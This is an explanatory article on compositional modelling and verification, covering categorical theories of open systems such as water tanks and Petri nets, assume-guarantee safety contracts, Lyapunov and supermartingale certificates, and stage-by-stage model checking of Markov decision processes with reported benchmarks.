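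One example of the cascade joins two counters, each of which flips between 0 and 1 when it receives a 1 and stays put when it receives a 0. The joined machine is presented as a counter modulo 4, but the update formula shows that it counts properly only while the outside input is 1. The pair then goes through 00, 10, 01 and 11 and returns to 00. If the input drops to 0 while the first counter is at 1, the first counter stops but keeps sending a 1 to the second, which goes on flipping. The formula describes the machine that the wiring produces, which may not be the one the designer intended.

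### Why the theory needs two kinds of arrows

A map from one Moore machine to another translates states, inputs and outputs, and translating then updating must give the same result as updating then translating. One such map drops tank 2, so a model of tank 1 alone is a legitimate simplification of the pair. For example, if the tanks hold (3, 1) and 2 litres arrive, they move to (3.5, 2), and dropping tank 2 leaves 3.5. Dropping tank 2 first leaves 3, which also moves to 3.5.

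There is no map to a model that tracks only the total amount of water, because the current total doesn't determine the next one. The states (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a total of 4 litres, but after an hour with an inflow of 2 they become (4, 2) and (2, 2), with totals of 6 and 4.

Runs of a machine are maps too. A clock can be modelled as a Moore machine whose states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and which advances by one each hour. A map from the clock to a tank assigns a content to every hour, consistent with the tank's update, so it is a run of the tank. In the table, the contents of tank 1 are a run with a constant inflow of 2, and the contents of tank 2 are a run with inflows of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The two runs combine into a run of the pair because the amounts tank 1 passes on are the amounts tank 2 receives. With a constant inflow of 2, the contents of tank 2 would have been 0, 2, 3 and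 3.5, and that run would not have combined with the run of tank 1. For the tanks, the answer to question 6 is that maps of the parts combine when they agree on the wires that connect the parts.

Joining systems and comparing them are different operations, so it makes no sense to chain "tank 1 feeds tank 2" with "this model simplifies that one." A double category keeps them apart by giving each its own kind of arrow. It also has squares, with arrows of one kind along the top and bottom and arrows of the other kind down the sides. In the double operadic theory, the objects are interfaces, together with one blank object. A system is an arrow from the blank object to its interface, and an interaction is an arrow from one interface to another, so chaining a system with an interaction gives a new system. Arrows of the other kind translate between interfaces. A map between systems is a square with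 one system along the top and the other along the bottom. Pasting squares side by side joins the maps of the parts into a map of the whole, and stacking them applies one simplification after another. By the laws of a double category, the result is the same whether the pasting or the stacking is done first.

Before this theory, category theorists mostly used operads or monoidal categories to join systems. An operad is a collection of ways to combine several things into one, and these ways of combining can be nested. The operad-based approach assigns a set of systems to each interface and treats each wiring diagram as an operation on those sets. In the monoidal approach, systems are the arrows of a monoidal category. Neither approach included maps between systems, so both left out runs, steady states and simplifications. Libkind and Myers argue that a theory needs these to study behaviour at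 all.

In 2017 John Baez, a mathematician who helped found applied category theory, and his colleagues added maps to the operad-based approach, but only between systems with the same interface. This excludes runs, because a clock and a tank have different interfaces. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis used double categories to allow maps between systems with different interfaces. But Courser treated systems as arrows with an input end and an output end, which assumes that every interface can be divided in two, and no longer treated the wiring as a separate object. Libkind and Myers object that this approach leads modellers to design an interface with one particular connection in mind. They prefer to fix the interface first, then use the wiring to specify how systems connect.

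If we join three tanks, the state is ((s₁, s₂), s₃) when we start with the first two and (s₁, (s₂, s₃)) when we start with the last two. These carry the same information but are not literally equal. The joining arrows are therefore called loose, because chaining them obeys the laws only up to such relabelling, while the comparing arrows, called tight, obey the laws exactly. Myers's first double-categorical account, from 2021, did not handle this properly in its examples. Libkind and Myers fixed the problem in 2025, and Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026), in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, developed another solution, which they conjecture to be equivalent. The tanks behave the same either way, but software that rearranges models without changing their meaning needs a rule for when two arrangements count as the same.

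### Gluing Petri nets along shared places

In a cascade, tank 1 affects tank 2 but not the other way round. This suits many engineered systems. Baez (2025) points out in *Double Categories of Open Systems* that in nature it is at best an approximation, because a system that can affect another can usually be affected in return. The alternative is to identify parts of one system with parts of the other, so that both act on the same thing.

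Petri nets are a standard example. A Petri net has a finite set of places, which hold tokens, and a finite set of transitions. Each transition uses up a fixed number of tokens from some places and puts a fixed number into others. A marking gives the number of tokens in each place. Chemists use Petri nets to model reactions, with tokens standing for molecules. In a net with places for hydrogen, oxygen and water, one transition uses up two hydrogen molecules and one oxygen molecule and produces two water molecules.

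An infection model can be very small. It has a place S for susceptible people and a place I for infected people, and one transition:

S + I → 2I

A susceptible person meets an infected one, and afterwards both are infected. A hospital model might have places for infected people I, free beds B, patients in hospital H and recovered people R, with one transition for admission and one for discharge:

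I + B → H

H → R + B

To make a net open, a modeller lists some ports and the place each one exposes. Here both nets expose I. The interaction is an undirected wiring diagram, which records only which ports belong together. Joining the nets along it merges the two copies of I into one place, so the joined net has 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 places and all three transitions.

Suppose there are three susceptible people, one infected person and one free bed. In the hospital model alone, the infected person can always get the bed. In the joined net, two more people can catch the infection before anyone goes to hospital, and then three people need the bed. This shortage can't occur in either model alone, because nobody can become infected in the hospital model and the infection model has no beds.

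To model how quantities change over time, modellers attach a rate constant to each transition and apply the law of mass action, under which a transition happens at its rate constant times the product of the amounts it uses. Suppose there are 900 susceptible people, 10 infected people and 5 free beds, with rate constants of 0.001 for infection and 0.1 for admission. Infection adds 0.001 × 900 × 10 = 9 people a day to I, and admission removes 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5, so the number of infected people in the joined model rises by 4 a day. Modellers can find this number by gluing the nets and then writing the equations, or by writing each net's equations and adding the terms for the shared place. Baez presents a theorem that the two methods always agree. It is a compositionality theorem in the sense used earlier, with the differential equations as the record of each part.

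Petri nets have maps as well. Libkind and Myers give a map from a model in which people recover for good to a simpler one in which they become susceptible again, merging the recovered people with the susceptible ones. Every sequence of events in the first model corresponds to a sequence in the second, but the second also allows a person to catch the infection twice. Another map includes the model with permanent recovery in a larger one where patients may also die. Baez recommends keeping such maps on record as a model grows, so that the mathematics includes the model's history. Maps also help to subdivide models. If an epidemiologist splits the population into ten age groups, the single infection transition becomes 100, one for each combination of a susceptible group and an infected group. Software can generate these from a map, so the modeller doesn't have to write them by hand.

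### What the theory covers and what it proves

Libkind and Myers sort systems theories into families that they call doctrines. In the doctrine of generalised Moore machines, systems connect through lenses, and each theory is determined by what counts as a change of state. For the tanks, a change is the next state. For differential equations, it is a rate of change. For a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts under uncertainty and sees only part of its setting, it is a probability distribution over next states. Systems that connect by gluing include Petri nets, circuit diagrams and the stock-flow diagrams common in public health, where boxes stand for amounts and pipes for the flows between them. These flows need not follow mass action, so an admission rate could stop rising when the beds run out. In another doctrine, a joined system keeps only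 those behaviours of the parts that agree on the variables they share. This doctrine covers some models in classical mechanics.

They mainly prove that, given a notion of change or a suitable category of diagrams, these constructions produce systems, interactions, composites and maps that obey all the laws of the theory, so nobody has to check the laws again for each kind of system. The constructions also turn translations between theories into compositionality theorems. One such translation is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each time step. If a tank loses water continuously at a rate of s/2 and gains it at a rate of a, then a one-hour step gives s + a − s/2 = s/2 + a, which is the tank from the first example. Applying Euler's method to two continuous tanks and then joining them gives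 the same machine as joining them first and then applying the method. *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2021) had already shown this for systems that share variables. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method is accurate. After one hour with an inflow of 2, a continuous tank that started empty holds about 1.57 litres, while Euler's method gives 2.

Libkind and Myers say their worked examples either generalize or restructure theories already in the literature. For instance, they expect to derive a result that Timothy Ngotiaoco proved directly in 2017 about Runge–Kutta, a more accurate method. So far, then, the paper mainly offers a language for organizing existing theories, with theorems that save repeated work.

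Libkind and Myers left for later a general theorem that behaviours of the parts, such as runs and steady states, combine into behaviours of the whole, as they did for the tanks. They also left reasoning about parts under assumptions about their surroundings, which Capucci and Myers took up in 2026, leaving its practical implementation to future work. Libkind and Myers also do not study how whole doctrines relate to one another, which matters for ARIA's hopes. Joining is well defined within one theory, but to connect an epidemic drawn as a Petri net to a power grid described by a lens-based system of equations, a modeller must still translate both into a common theory and show that the translation preserves whatever matters.

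*Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) quotes ARIA's description of the project that Myers leads. The project includes verifying when a simpler model can safely replace a detailed one in systems that mix continuous motion with discrete events. It also includes developing data formats for storing and exchanging models.

There are also few theorems about how particular joined systems behave. According to Baez's overview, as of September 2025 nobody had proved anything about the dynamics of open Petri nets with rates, partly because few people had tried. These nets had mainly been used in epidemiology software, rather than in mathematical chemistry, where one might have expected them. Most theorems in chemistry concern reaction networks, whose basic units are combinations of species such as H⁺ + OH⁻. Gluing works on single species, so these theorems do not transfer easily to open Petri nets.

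### What a modeller gains over Modelica

Engineers joined models long before this theory existed. In Modelica, a widely used language for physical systems, a modeller writes an equation such as m·dv/dt = −kx − cv for a weight on a damped spring, and the compiler works out which quantity to calculate from which. Modelica also has rules for connecting components. When two pipes meet, their pressures must be equal and their flows must add up to zero, much as the terms for a shared place add up in a glued Petri net. *Rumoca* (2026) notes that users do not have to implement these rules again because the language enforces them, and it also describes Modelica's libraries of reusable components.

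Modelica is more flexible than a Moore machine in one respect. The tank above has a fixed input and a fixed output, so an engineer who wants to know what inflow would keep it at 6 litres has to rearrange the model. In an equation-based language like Modelica, the same equation can be solved for either the input or the output. *Modeling and simulation of large-scale Systems* (2019) gives this as a main reason such languages emerged, since a model is easier to reuse if it does not specify in advance which quantities are known.

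So joining models is not new in itself, but the categorical approach adds three things. First, AlgebraicJulia's *Composing open dynamical systems I* (2021) points out that a traditional tool has fixed rules for combining systems, whereas AlgebraicJulia users can define new rules and move between them. Second, the mathematics includes maps between models, so a program can record that one model simplifies another and check that the simplification still holds after the models are joined. Third, a single diagram can have several meanings. The infection net can be read as describing individual tokens or as giving differential equations, and the translation theorems guarantee that both readings respect gluing.

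Baez lists similar advantages over traditional software for public health: experts can build parts separately and combine them, models stay separate from the ways of analysing them, and subdividing a population does not require rewriting the model. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) adds that category theory supports transformations that substantially speed up large, subdivided models. These advantages, if real, should show up when the same team, or two comparable teams, build the same joined model in Modelica and in a categorical tool and compare the hours spent, the errors made and the running time. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, the case for categorical tools rests on what they can express that Modelica cannot, such as systems that are not made of equations and maps between models.

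Some engineers have used ideas from category theory without adopting the whole theory. The *Exergetic Port-Hamiltonian Systems Modeling Language* (2024), designed for physical systems that exchange energy, has a syntax based on the same undirected wiring diagrams used to join Petri nets. Its users draw boxes and connections, and category theory precisely defines what it means to nest them.

ARIA now expects AI agents to do much of the modelling, so the categorical tools will have to be as easy for AI to work with as Modelica is. A Modelica model is a plain text file, and *Rumoca* argues that this matters more as language models become a standard engineering tool, because they can read the file directly and propose changes to it. ARIA's project also plans to work on data formats, partly so that other teams can use its models at all.

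## Can safety proofs of the parts be combined into a proof for the whole?

Joining two models produces a larger model, but the larger model still has to be proved safe. One obstacle is that a part rarely meets its specification unconditionally. A tank that never overflows in normal use will overflow if someone pours in enough water. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed giving each part of a program an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee of what the part will do while the assumption holds. An engineer then matches the guarantees of some parts with the assumptions of others. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, has become standard in model checking, the automatic checking of a model against a specification. Capucci and Myers gave the method a categorical form in April 2026.

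### Certifying the two tanks

Their starting point is a Moore machine with a view v and an update u, plus three yes-or-no properties. The property φ picks out the safe states, α the inputs that meet the assumption, and γ the outputs that meet the guarantee. The machine counts as certified if two conditions hold for every state s and input i:

φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

Here ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The first condition is that a machine in a safe state moves to a safe state whenever it receives an acceptable input. The second is that a machine in a safe state gives an acceptable output. The certificate for the heated tank had this form, with temperatures from 16 to 24 degrees as the safe states and disturbances of at most 1 degree as the acceptable inputs.

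In the two-tank cascade, a tank holding *s* litres passes on *s*/2 every hour and receives *a* litres, so it then holds *s*/2 + *a*. Suppose a tank is safe when it holds at most 4 litres, and assume it receives at most 2 litres an hour. A safe tank then keeps at most 2 litres and gains at most 2, so it never exceeds 4, and it passes on at most 2. An assumption and a guarantee together form a contract, which here is "at most 2 in, at most 2 out".

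The wiring needs a certificate too. Write α and γ for the assumptions and guarantees of the parts, α′ and γ′ for those of the joined system, and w and w# for the two maps of the wiring lens. The conditions are:

γ(o) ∧ α′(a) ⇒ α(w#(o, a))

γ(o) ⇒ γ′(w(o))

The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside input, must imply the parts' assumptions. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole. In the cascade, tank 1 receives the outside inflow, which is at most 2 by assumption. Tank 2 receives tank 1's outflow, which is at most 2 by tank 1's guarantee. Both assumptions hold, so neither tank ever exceeds 4 litres if both start within that limit.

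The proof did not require examining pairs of tank contents. This saves little work for two tanks, but for 1,000 identical tanks in a row, one certificate covers every tank, and the same short wiring check applies at each of the 999 connections.

The two conditions on a machine look like its update and view, except that they relate properties instead of values. Capucci and Myers use this resemblance to define a certified Moore machine as a Moore machine built from sets that come with a property, and a certified wiring as a lens built from the same kind of sets. These lenses chain in the usual way, and chaining two certified lenses gives another certified lens, which is enough to prove that certificates combine when machines do.

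### A loop that fails the check

Now suppose we pump the outflow of tank 2 back into tank 1 along with the fresh water. Tank 1 receives a + s₂/2 litres. Each term is at most 2, so we can conclude only that the inflow is at most 4. The contract for tank 1 allows at most 2, so the wiring condition fails.

It should fail, because no water leaves the loop and the total content grows by 2 litres every hour. If both tanks start empty, their contents in litres after each of the first four hours are (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), so tank 1 passes its limit in the fourth hour. Each tank's certificate remains correct, but tank 1 receives more water than its certificate allows for.

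A system can fail the check and still be safe, because the contracts may be badly chosen. Suppose that half of tank 2's outflow drains away and the rest returns to tank 1. With 2 litres an hour arriving from outside, the old contract still fails, since tank 1 might receive 2 + 1 = 3 litres an hour. But for any number r, a tank that receives at most r litres an hour can stay within 2r litres and pass on at most r litres an hour. With r = 4, tank 1 receives at most 2 + 4/2 = 4 litres an hour, as its new contract assumes, and so does tank 2. Both tanks therefore stay within 8 litres, which is the level they approach. If all the water returns, the contracts require 2 + r ≤ r, which no r satisfies.

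We can find the right contract for the tanks with a line of algebra, but finding one for a program or a neural network may be the hardest part of the proof. The wiring rule only checks contracts that somebody has already proposed. Researchers in model checking have long tried to automate the search for contracts. In 2003, for example, Jamieson Cobleigh and colleagues published a way to learn suitable assumptions.

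The delay in each tank keeps the argument for the loop from being circular, even though each tank's safety depends on the other's. A tank's outflow depends on its present content and not on the water arriving now, so safe contents this hour lead to acceptable flows this hour, which lead to safe contents next hour. Without the delay the argument would fail. For example, two pipes that instantly pass on whatever they receive would each meet the contract "at most 2 in, at most 2 out", but if we joined them in a loop, a flow of 100 litres an hour would be as consistent as a flow of 1. A Moore machine rules this out because its view depends only on its state.

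Contracts also lose information about how the states of the parts are related. If the loop receives no outside water, the total never changes, so tanks that start with 4 litres and 0 litres always hold 4 litres between them. Separate upper limits on the two tanks can prove only that the total is at most 8 litres, because each tank needs a limit of 4. To prove the bound of 4 litres, an engineer has to include the total in the certificate, which means studying the two tanks together.

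### Transferring a certificate to a more detailed model

The other rule Capucci and Myers prove is about maps between systems. If a map σ sends the states of a detailed machine to those of a simpler one, and the simpler machine has a certificate, then the detailed machine has one too. A detailed state counts as safe if σ sends it to a safe state, and the assumption and guarantee carry over in the same way.

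For example, an engineer might model a tank as two compartments with l and r litres. Each compartment keeps half its water and receives half of the inflow a, so the next contents are l/2 + a/2 and r/2 + a/2. These add up to (l + r)/2 + a, which is the update of the simple tank, so adding the two contents is a map to the simple model. If the compartments hold 3 and 1 litres and 2 litres arrive, they next hold 2.5 and 1.5 litres, and the simple tank stays at 4. The certificate for the simple tank therefore proves that l + r never exceeds 4, without any new check. The same argument works for 1,000 compartments. However, the map has to be exact, and many simplifications that engineers use are only approximate.

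Applied to runs, which are maps from the clock to a machine, the rule gives the guarantee people want from a safety proof, that every later state is safe if the first state is safe and every input meets the assumption.

Using the two rules together, an engineer can simplify each part, certify the simple versions and check the wiring once, and the result holds for the detailed parts joined in the same way. The framework also covers machines whose next state is random or not fully determined, once the engineer decides what makes a collection of possible next states safe.

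For ordinary Moore machines, most of this restates earlier work. Capucci and Myers cite assume-guarantee work on these machines from 1994 and 2002, and claim only to be the first, to their knowledge, to use categorical methods for it. Their contribution so far is a uniform statement with proofs that don't have to be repeated for each new kind of system. They report no experiments or implementation.

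### Lyapunov functions and the small-gain theorem

Control engineers often want a system to settle down after a disturbance as well as stay inside a safe set. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove, without solving a system's equations, that it will settle. The proof needs a function V of the state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl full of honey.

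A tank with content x and inflow a gains and loses water continuously, at the rate dx/dt = −x/2 + a. If there is no inflow, we can use V = x² to prove that the tank drains toward empty, because dV/dt = 2x · (−x/2) = −V.

With inflow, V can rise. Eduardo Sontag, a control theorist, introduced a suitable notion of stability for this case in 1989, called input-to-state stability. It requires the state to stay within a bound that has two terms. One depends on the starting state and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest input. To certify it, an engineer looks for a V that satisfies

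α(a) ≥ dV/dt + κ(V),

where α measures the size of the input and κ is a function that starts at zero and keeps increasing. For the tank, dV/dt = −x² + 2xa. Since 2xa is never more than x²/2 + 2a², we get

2a² ≥ dV/dt + V/2.

So V must fall whenever V/2 is greater than 2a², that is, when the tank holds more than 2a litres. With an inflow of 2 litres an hour, a tank holding more than 4 litres drains towards 4.

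Capucci and Myers treat such a V as a quantitative version of the property φ. V gives a size instead of a yes-or-no answer, and "at least as large as" replaces "implies". They build this case separately because it does not quite fit their general construction, since comparing rates of change needs a different kind of ordering.

Now let the first continuous tank feed the second. The inflow of tank 2 is x₁/2, and 2(x₁/2)² = V₁/2, so its inequality reads V₁/2 ≥ dV₂/dt + V₂/2. Adding the inequality of tank 1 gives

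2a² ≥ d(V₁ + V₂)/dt + V₂/2.

The V₁ terms have cancelled, so nothing in this inequality makes tank 1 settle. If we count tank 1 twice, we get

4a² ≥ d(2V₁ + V₂)/dt + V₁/2 + V₂/2,

and 2V₁ + V₂ is a Lyapunov function for the pair.

Capucci and Myers track such losses with a quantity called slack. Slacks add up as systems are joined, and the joined system counts as stable only if some tendency to settle remains. Their rule adds slacks even for parts that do not interact, so it is more cautious than the calculation above. Each tank's inequality already uses half of the allowance, so the rule would reject this pair. An engineer would then have to start from a sharper Lyapunov function.

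The classical result for loops is George Zames's 1966 small-gain theorem. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify its input. A loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. Each tank has a gain of 1, because a steady inflow of r eventually produces an outflow of r. If a fraction f of tank 2's outflow returns to tank 1, the gain around the loop is f, so the theorem proves stability for every f < 1. Lyapunov functions give the same answer. Without outside inflow, cV₁ + V₂ always falls if c > 1 and cf² < 1, and such a c exists exactly when f < 1.

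The slack requirement therefore serves a similar purpose to the small-gain condition, but applies to any wiring. Control theorists have also extended the small-gain theorem to larger networks, so this is a smaller advance than it may seem. Capucci and Myers's worked example joins two systems in sequence. They note that Sontag had already shown that this preserves stability, so here too they offer a new formulation but no new stability result.

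### Checking a task stage by stage

Another line of work, on Markov decision processes, has produced software and measured run times. In these processes, an agent sees the current state and chooses an action, whose outcome is random. A scheduler is a rule for choosing the actions. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute, for example, the highest probability of reaching a goal under any scheduler. They usually store every state and typically run out of memory at around 100 million states.

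In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) draw a large process as a string diagram. Each box is a stage with entrances and exits, such as a room with doors, and each wire connects an exit of one stage to an entrance of another. Their program solves each stage once, then combines the results according to the diagram.

They had to work out what to record. Suppose a robot gets through one stage with probability 0.8, collecting 10 points, and through the next with probability 0.5, collecting 4. Weighted by the chance of getting through, the stages are worth 8 and 2 points. The robot completes both with probability 0.4 and then has 14 points, so the joined stages are worth 5.6. Now replace the opening stage with one that the robot gets through with probability 0.4, collecting 20 points. It is still worth 8, but the joined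 stages are worth only 0.2 × 24 = 4.8. As with Alice's answers, the values of the parts do not determine the value of the whole. If the record also includes the probabilities p₁ and p₂ along with the values r₁ and r₂, the joined value is

p₁r₂ + r₁p₂,

which gives 0.8 × 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.6 and 0.4 × 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.8.

Watanabe and colleagues say category theory guided them to this record. They required the records to form a category of the same kind as the diagrams, in which one can chain arrows, place them side by side and bend wires back into loops. Values form such a category when combined with probabilities, but not alone. The researchers then used general constructions to handle two-way traffic between stages and the choice of scheduler. A careful programmer could have found the formula without category theory, but with it they could tell when the record contained enough information.

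They tested a Python program, CompMDP, on three benchmarks of their own design. One, called Patrol, has tasks inside rooms, rooms inside floors, floors inside buildings and buildings inside a neighbourhood. CompMDP solved versions with 100 million to a billion states in 21 to 30 seconds on a dual-core computer. Most of the speed came from reusing results for identical parts. When the researchers labelled some of these parts as different, the time for one version rose from 21 seconds to 42 and then 83. CompMDP took 22 seconds to solve a similar model with 100 million states, which PRISM failed to solve in 20 minutes. On a smaller benchmark, which models sending data packets, CompMDP took 1 to 3 seconds and PRISM about a minute. But CompMDP's performance depended on how finely it divided the model. It ran out of time when it split the packet models into single states, and it did best when it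 handed the whole lower layer to PRISM.

CompMDP records the results of every scheduler that might turn out to be best, and there can be a huge number of them. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) replaces this list with an approximation. Suppose one scheduler reaches the two doors of a room with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with 0.6 and 0.2. If the goal is reachable from the two doors with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, the first scheduler reaches it with probability 0.37 and the second with 0.54. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the first achieves 0.53 and the second 0.26. Neither scheduler is better in general, so the program approximates the curve of best trade-offs, with guaranteed upper and lower bounds. The researchers built the program on Storm and compared it with Storm's usual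 method, which works on the whole model. The table gives some of the results at the finer of their two precision settings, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory.

| Benchmark | States | Storm on the whole model | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 22 s |
| One-way grid of 250 × 250 large rooms | 660 million | out of memory | 141 s |
| Two-way grid of 100 × 100 small rooms | 0.85 million | 19 s | out of time |
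| Two-way grid of 200 × 200 small rooms | 3.4 million | 145 s | out of time |

The method failed on the two-way grids because their rooms have more than three exits, and the trade-off curves then require a lot of computation. Coarser bounds can also be useless. On a one-way grid of dice games, the coarse setting left an error of 1, which is the full range of a probability, while the finer setting brought the error below 0.001.

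Loops can magnify errors, as returning the water did with the tanks. In an example from the same paper, each attempt at a task succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and the agent tries again with probability 0.99. The range for one attempt is only 0.008 wide, but the chance of eventual success is between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. Accurate results for the parts therefore do not ensure an accurate result for the whole.

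Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, let the rest of the diagram determine which trade-offs to compute. One of their algorithms solved the two-way grids in 32 and 187 seconds, but Storm's whole-model method took 15 and 126 seconds on the same machine. Another solved a one-way grid of 660 million states in 273 seconds, where both the whole-model method and the earlier method ran out of memory. Each of the new algorithms ran out of time on some benchmarks that another solved. The researchers have not proved that the algorithms always finish, but when they do, the error is within the stated limit. The benchmarks are synthetic, although the researchers say they reflect structures common in network protocols and planning.

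Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, ask whether an agent can visit certain states infinitely often with probability 1, as when a robot must always be able to return to its charger. They prove that a stage's record must list, for each strategy that does not lose within the stage, the exits the agent may reach and whether it may visit one of the marked states on the way. The exact probabilities are irrelevant. They also give a method that runs in polynomial time, whereas a direct method takes exponentially longer as the number of exits grows.

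Category theory helped produce a faster computation here, but mainly early in the work. In the paper on Pareto curves, Watanabe and colleagues remark that their definitions, results and proofs stand "without any use of category theory". The speed comes from reusing results for repeated parts and never building the whole model. Storm and PRISM provide much of the software.

These results also address a different problem from the ten-part chemical plant. In a string diagram of stages, the agent is in one stage at a time, so ten stages with 100 states each have 1,000 states in total, whereas ten machines with 100 states each that run at once have 10²⁰ joint states. The parts of a power grid or an epidemic also run at once. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits sequential tasks better than parallel systems, which they believe would need much richer records. For parallel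 systems, they point to an earlier assume-guarantee framework for probabilistic models, which uses contracts and has no categorical basis. That framework cannot always find the contracts automatically, but experts on a system often know which ones to propose.

### Certificates without category theory

Machine learning researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train a controller together with a function V that certifies it. Despite random disturbances, the controller must bring the system to a target region and avoid an unsafe one. V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least some number λ at every unsafe state. It must also fall on average at each step until the system reaches the target. A quantity that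 never rises on average is called a supermartingale. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1 or less, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. With λ = 100, the system therefore enters the unsafe region with a probability of at most 1%. Developers can also use the method to check an existing controller or repair one that fails.

These guarantees combine in sequence. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, split a long task into a graph of shorter ones, where the target region of one is the starting region of the next. They train and certify a controller for each short task as it is needed. Since each guarantee holds from every state in its starting region, the probabilities multiply. Five tasks guaranteed at 99% each give about 95% overall,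 but five at 90% give 59%. For this reason they also proved a tighter bound on the chance of failure. They tested the method in a simulated environment of nine rooms with random disturbances, and found that splitting the task was necessary. The method still requires an explicit mathematical model of the system's dynamics.

Here, the end of one task matches the start of the next much as guarantees match assumptions, but Žikelić and colleagues used ordinary probability theory for their proofs. Simulation results can be joined in a similar way, also with ordinary probability theory. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) combines results from separately simulated scenarios, correcting for the difference between the conditions in which one scenario ends and those in which the simulations of the next began. Suppose a tester simulates cars entering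 a junction, half of them slowly and half fast, and 1% of the slow cars and 5% of the fast ones collide. The simulated collision rate is 3%, but if 80% of cars leave the previous stretch of road fast, the corrected estimate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. The method gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof, and it works if the future depends only on the present state and the simulations cover the conditions that actually arise.

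Certificates can also reduce the need to divide a system. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) verify whole computer chip designs. They build a small automaton that detects violations of the specification, and train a neural network to assign each state a rank. The rank must never rise, and it must fall each time the automaton is in a state that a violating run would have to visit infinitely often. Since the rank cannot fall forever, no violating run exists if these conditions hold. A solver then checks the conditions for every possible single step of the design, including steps absent from the training data. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers can retrain the network.

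A prototype of this method ran on 194 standard problems. For any time limit under five hours, it solved on average 60% more problems than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv, another academic tool, and 11% more than the leading commercial tool. It was also faster than the commercial tool on 75% of the problems. These results are stronger than those for string diagrams because the problems were standard and the competitors included mature commercial software. The prototype searched for a certificate for the whole design and did not need contracts for its parts.

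Capucci and Myers hope to connect the two traditions. Their rules currently cover the requirement that a system stay in safe states and, through the separate construction for Lyapunov functions, input-to-state stability. They want to extend the rules to supermartingale certificates, which researchers including Giacobbe and Žikelić have since adapted to a much wider range of specifications. An engineer could then train a certificate for each part and use the wiring rule to obtain one for the whole. Songyuan Zhang and colleagues came close to this in 2023 without category theory. They trained neural networks as input-to-state Lyapunov functions for the parts of a networked system, then combined these functions into a proof that the whole system is stable. To improve on this, a categorical version would have to handle parts and connections that such methods cannot, or remove the need for a new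 proof that certificates combine each time a new kind is introduced.

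## How is uncertainty represented when models are combined?

The heated tank's certificate covered any disturbance of up to 1 degree, without using probabilities. The supermartingale certificates depend on how likely each disturbance is. A model joined from several fields will usually contain both chance, which has known probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a single probability. The economist Frank Knight wrote about this second kind in 1921.

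Chance and Knightian uncertainty are hard to combine. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a process we know nothing about outputs heads or tails. If the process has no access to the result of the toss, its output matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2, even if it always outputs heads. If it does have access, it can copy the result, reverse it or do anything in between, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

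Suppose an attacker gets into a control room if their pick matches a coin toss. A model that records one coin toss and one unknown pick, but not which came first or what the attacker could see, has to give the same answer whether or not the attacker saw the coin. An answer of 1/2 understates the danger from an attacker who sees the coin, while "anything from 0 to 1" is useless for one who doesn't. This problem arises only when a coin toss is combined with an unknown pick, because two coin tosses give the same probabilities in either order, and two unknown picks give the same four possibilities.

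### Copying and discarding

Markov categories, which Tobias Fritz proposed in 2020 as a foundation for probability, give category theorists a general setting for chance. A Markov category is a monoidal category in which every object X has two extra arrows. One copies X, going from X to X⊗X, where ⊗ means "side by side", and the other discards X, going from X to an empty wire. The two copies are interchangeable, copying either of them again gives the same three copies, and copying X then discarding one copy changes nothing. Carrying out a step and discarding its output is also the same as discarding its input.

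The standard example has finite sets as objects and tables of probabilities as arrows, with a column for each input. Chaining two arrows means multiplying their tables as matrices. The discard rule holds because each column adds up to 1. Copying a result is different from repeating the step that produced it. If we toss a fair coin and copy the result, we get two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2, but if we toss it twice, we get four outcomes with probability 1/4 each. A step is deterministic if, for every input, copying its result gives the same probabilities as repeating the step.

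A string diagram in such a category shows which quantities are independent. Suppose a tank is too hot on 10% of days, and each of two alarms sounds with probability 0.9 on hot days and 0.1 on other days. In the diagram, the wire for the tank's condition splits at a copy, and each branch enters one alarm's box. Each alarm sounds on 18% of days. If the alarms were independent, both would sound on about 3% of days, but both actually sound on 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9% of days. Conditioning on whether the tank is hot means cutting its wire, which leaves the alarm boxes unconnected, so the alarms are independent once we know the tank's condition.

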